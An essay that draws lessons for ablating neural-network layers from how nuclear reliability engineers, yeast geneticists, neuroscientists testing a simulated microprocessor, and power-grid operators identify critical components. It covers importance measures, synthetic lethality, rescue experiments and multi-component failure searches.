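Nuclear engineers, geneticists, neuroscientists and power-grid operators also have to find the critical parts of systems too large for them to test every combination of parts. Their systems differ from neural networks in ways that limit each comparison, but these specialists have long experience of how a measure of importance can mislead.

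### Two kinds of importance in a nuclear plant

Reliability engineers calculate the risk of an accident from how likely each part is to fail and which combinations of failures would cause the accident. They then describe each part's importance in two ways. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that a part contributes, and risk achievement worth is how many times greater the risk would be if the part had already failed:

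Fussell–Vesely importance = risk from accidents that involve the part's failure ÷ total risk

risk achievement worth = total risk if the part has failed ÷ total risk

Suppose a system fails if part 1 fails, or if parts 2 and 3 both fail. Part 1 fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and parts 2 and 3 each fail independently with probability 10⁻². Parts 2 and 3 therefore both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, and the system fails with probability of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

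| | Part 1 | Part 2 or part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from accidents that involve it | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 1% | 99% |
| Total risk if it has failed | 1 | 10⁻² |
| Risk achievement worth | 9,900 | 99 |

(Parts 2 and 3 each have a share of 99% because the same accident involves both.)

The two measures rank the parts in opposite orders because they measure different things. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk achievement worth for deciding which parts most need maintenance. For deciding what to improve, it recommends a measure that ranks parts in the same order as Fussell–Vesely importance. In the example, halving part 2's failure probability would almost halve the total risk, while halving part 1's would lower it by only 0.5%, even though the system cannot work without part 1.

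Risk achievement worth resembles an ablation, except that it accounts for the chance that other parts fail too. If an engineer disconnected part 2 while part 3 was working, the system would carry on as before, so part 2 would have a necessity of 0. Its risk achievement worth is 99 because part 3 might also fail. An ablation doesn't include this chance because layers don't fail at random.

US regulators use both measures. Under *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a plant's owner can apply less strict requirements to parts that matter little to safety. In a 2006 guide, the NRC accepted a method for identifying those parts from NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. The NRC reviewed the guide in June 2025 and noted issues for future consideration, but still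 lists the 2006 version. The method makes a part a candidate for the safety-significant class if any one of these is true:

- Its Fussell–Vesely importance, added up over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005.
- Its risk achievement worth is above 2.
- The risk achievement worth of a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables the part and others like it, is above 20.

In NEI's worked example, a valve has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.011 and a risk achievement worth of 1.7, meaning that losing this valve alone would multiply the risk by 1.7. But a common cause that stopped it and two other valves from opening would multiply the risk by 54, so all three count as candidates.

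A part that meets none of the criteria still has to pass further checks. Analysts recalculate its importance with higher and lower rates of human error and common-cause failure, consider fires, earthquakes and shutdowns separately, and submit the results to a panel of experts. Even if the panel agrees that a safety-related part has low significance, the NRC still requires the owner to keep it installed and working. An engineer who deletes a layer because of a low cosine score removes it entirely, with much weaker evidence that it is unimportant.

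In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, called the choice of thresholds for these measures somewhat arbitrary and warned that a group of parts can be important even if no single member is. For example, suppose we replace parts 2 and 3 with three parts that cause an accident only if all three fail, and each has a 0.0005 probability of failing. Each then has a Fussell–Vesely importance of about 0.0001 and a risk achievement worth of 1.25, well below the thresholds. Yet if all three had failed, the risk would be about a million times greater.

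ACRS also noted that the measures depend heavily on the risk model, so a model that leaves out fires or human error will distort them. Analysts of neural networks, by contrast, can remove a layer from the real system and run it, but they have no diagram showing which combinations of missing layers would cause which failures.

### Deleting genes from yeast

Geneticists can test whether a cell needs a gene by deleting it. This is valuable because a gene's activity is a poor guide to whether the cell needs it. In *Correlation between transcript profiles and fitness of deletion mutants*, Tai, Snoek and colleagues (2007) picked 27 yeast genes that were consistently more active without oxygen than with it. They deleted each one and grew the altered yeast in competition without oxygen. Only five of the deletions put the yeast at a disadvantage.

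*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a similar result for whole genomes. It compares how each gene's activity changed between two growth conditions with how the fitness of bacteria lacking that gene changed. If bacteria switched on genes when they needed them, the two changes would have a strong negative correlation. Over 14 comparisons, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to +0.11. Many genes for making essential molecules were less active when the bacteria fed on acetate than on lactate, although the bacteria needed them in both conditions.

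But single deletions can also miss genes that matter. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) reports that only about 20% of them are individually necessary for survival under standard conditions. *Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks* gives several reasons why deleting one of the others may have no visible effect. The yeast may need the gene only in conditions nobody tested, such as when a particular nutrient is missing. A duplicate gene may take over, or a different chemical pathway may do the same job. By one estimate, duplicates account for at least 25% of the deletions that seem harmless.

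Geneticists find backups by deleting genes in pairs. Two genes are synthetically lethal if the cell survives losing either one but dies without both. If one deletion slows growth to 90% of normal and another to 80%, researchers expect the double mutant to grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the normal rate. Slower growth than that is called a negative interaction, and synthetic lethality is the extreme case.

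Laboratory robots have let researchers test almost every pair of yeast genes. Usaj and colleagues describe a collection of about 23 million double mutants covering around 90% of the genes, with some genes represented by several mutations. About 550,000 of these mutants, or 2.4%, showed a negative interaction, though most of the interactions were presumably much milder than synthetic lethality. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* reviews an earlier screen that combined mutations in 132 genes with about 4,700 harmless deletions. Nearly 4,000 pairs, or 0.6%, left the yeast sick or dead. These pairs involved about 1,000 genes, so harmful pairs can be rare even when many genes belong to at least one.

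A backup can differ from the part it replaces. Talavera, Robertson and Lovell (2013), in *The Role of Protein Interactions in Mediating Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality*, found that gene duplication explains only a minority of synthetically lethal pairs. In most pairs, the two genes' proteins have related functions and share some interaction partners. Looking for backups only among near-copies of a gene would therefore miss most of them. Using a similarity score to search for duplicated layers could miss backups in the same way.

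The screens also found about 350,000 positive interactions, in which the double mutant did better than expected. Usaj and colleagues explain that this can happen when two proteins belong to the same non-essential complex. Losing the first protein disables the complex, so losing the second does no further harm. In a neural network, a layer may likewise seem redundant if the analyst has already removed an earlier layer it depends on.

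### Rescue experiments as a control

Deleting a gene can cause unintended damage, much as an ablation can. Some genes overlap or lie close together, so deleting one can disable its neighbour. Usaj and colleagues estimate that this may have affected the results for 392 genes, or fewer than 7% of those tested.

A rescue experiment helps rule out such side effects. Peng and colleagues, who adapted the idea to language models, describe how biologists disable a gene, see that the cell has lost a function, and then put the gene back to see whether the function returns. If the function was lost because the deletion harmed a neighbouring gene, adding a working copy of the deleted gene elsewhere in the cell would not restore it.

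A rescue experiment can mislead if it restores a function by making a different gene unusually active, because that gene may not perform the function in a normal cell. *Molecular evolution in light of regulatory-coding epistasis* describes experiments in which cells that could not make a nutrient recovered when researchers increased the activity of other genes.

The comparison with neural networks is weakest for rescue experiments. Putting a deleted layer back restores the original network exactly, so the output always recovers and the experiment tests nothing. Rescue is informative only if several parts are missing and the experimenter restores some of them, as Peng and colleagues did with parallel streams. To check for side effects, an analyst needs a different control, such as a random disturbance of the same size.

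A mutant yeast strain can also adjust the activity of its other genes as it grows through many cell divisions, while a network that isn't retrained keeps the same weights. A gene deletion may therefore seem harmless partly because the strain has compensated for it, which a network cannot do in an ordinary ablation.

### Testing the methods of neuroscience on a microchip

Neuroscientists record from neurons to see when they are active, and study brain damage (lesions) to see which abilities disappear. Their conclusions are hard to check because nobody knows in detail how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording therefore applied the same methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. They treated starting up each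 of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a behaviour of the chip.

The recordings contained many patterns that would interest a neuroscientist. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. The relationship probably arose because the game went through different stages. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time, and some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them did not reveal how the chip processes information.

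They then removed each transistor in turn.

| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

Removal identified the transistors that the chip needed to start each game, but not what they do. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is not specialised for Donkey Kong, because it belongs to a simple circuit such as one that adds binary numbers. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single operation. The same caution applies to ablating a layer. If removing layer 16 makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, the layer might detect harmful requests, or it might do something more general that refusals depend on.

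The results also do not show that 1,565 transistors are useless. The simulation covered only the start of three games, and many of these transistors may not have been needed during that time. Jonas and Kording also removed them one at a time, which would not reveal a transistor's importance if another could perform its function.

They warn against generalising from a processor to a brain. Brains are noisy, contain many types of cell and can sometimes recover from damage. In some respects a neural network is more like the chip, because an experimenter can record and change every part of it. But engineers designed the chip and know what each circuit does. A network is produced by training, and for most trained models nobody has comparable knowledge to check an analyst's conclusions against. A layer is also far larger than a transistor and can do several jobs at once.

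### Losing one line of a power grid

Grid operators need to know which transmission lines the grid cannot run without, and a line's load, the share of its capacity in use, can be a misleading guide. In *Critical links and nonlocal rerouting in complex supply networks*, Witthaut, Rohden and colleagues (2015) removed lines from a simplified model of the British grid. They called a line critical if its loss left the generators and consumers permanently out of step. In one version of the model, a moderately loaded line was critical even though a more heavily loaded one was not.

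The difference was whether the power could take another route. If a line carries 80 units and other routes have room for 90 more, the grid can probably lose it. A line carrying 40 units is likely to be critical if the other routes have room for only 30. Witthaut and colleagues developed two measures that take rerouting into account, and tested them on 66,000 lines in 400 versions of the model. Their measures misclassified 395 and 920 lines, while load misclassified 3,149. Load's error rate was only 4.7%, but calling every line safe would also give few errors if most lines are not critical.

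Both of the new measures use only the state of the grid before anything fails. Observation can therefore predict the effect of a loss quite well if it takes the rest of the system into account. Comparing a layer's input and output doesn't do this. But the grid measures work partly because the equations for power flow are known, and Witthaut and colleagues tested the measures on the same simplified model they had used to derive them. They recommend using the measures to decide which lines to study in more detailed simulations.

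In practice, power grid operators simulate the loss of components directly. Under the N−1 rule, a grid with N components must keep working after losing any one of them. *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs* (2022) reports that the industry tests the loss of each component on its own and some combinations of losses.

Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, showed how many dangerous combinations can remain in a grid that passes the single-loss test. They adjusted a model of the Polish grid, with 2,896 lines and transformers, so that losing any one would not overload the others beyond their emergency limits. An exhaustive search of the 4.2 million pairs of components found 540, about one in 7,800, whose joint loss would cut off at least 5% of demand. They estimated that another 64,000 sets of three would do so even though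 no two of the three would be enough. If we call a component necessary only when losing it alone causes a blackout of that size, none of the 2,896 is necessary, yet the grid still needs its power lines.

Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for a grid too. Each simulation took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so on one computer, testing all the pairs would take two to three and a half weeks, and testing all 4 billion sets of three would take roughly 40 to 60 years. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) also describes exhaustive testing of large grids as intractable beyond pairs.

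Rezaei and colleagues used a faster search called Random Chemistry:

1. Remove 80 random components at once, and try new sets until one causes a large blackout.
2. Test random subsets of 40 until one of them also causes a blackout. Repeat with subsets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5.
3. Within the last five, test every pair, then every set of three, and so on, until a set causes a blackout.

Each successful search took about 47 simulations on average, and repeated searches found all 540 dangerous pairs. An analyst could use the same method to look for small groups of layers or attention heads whose joint removal destroys a behaviour. The analyst would first have to set aside any layer whose removal alone destroys the behaviour, because a large random set would usually include one and the search would keep finding it. Exhaustive testing is simpler for pairs of layers, but the search would be more useful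 for larger groups or for the hundreds of attention heads in a typical model.

Rezaei and colleagues combined their results with failure probabilities to estimate how much each component contributes to the risk of large blackouts. Halving the failure probabilities of three lines would reduce that risk by 33%. However, they assumed initial failures happen independently, which is often untrue.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how linked failures can bring down a grid. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, calculations throughout that morning had shown the system to be N−1 secure. Generators began to disconnect at 12:32, many of them because the voltage was too high. The voltage kept rising as more of them disconnected, and the blackout was complete at 12:33:29. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the circumstances had gone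 far beyond what the N−1 rule covers. It had an interest in that conclusion, but an expert panel also found that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the panel's final report.

Grid operators test what happens when several components fail at once to prevent accidents. They can change the grid until it passes, so its backups are there by design. Model analysts remove several layers at once to find out what a model relies on, and the model usually hasn't been trained to keep working when a layer is removed.

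### How far the common lesson goes

In all four fields, observation can suggest which parts to test, but finding out what happens without a part better shows whether the system needs it. Removing one part at a time can miss the importance of parts that have backups. The evidence for this comes from the yeast screens and the grid simulations, because Jonas and Kording never removed transistors in pairs. The nuclear measures are calculated from a risk model, so they show how backups can hide a part's importance but not how common backups are.

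Negative interactions appeared in 2.4% of the yeast mutants, and one pair in 7,800 was dangerous in the Polish grid. These proportions are specific to their fields and don't help to estimate how many pairs of layers in a language model compensate for each other.
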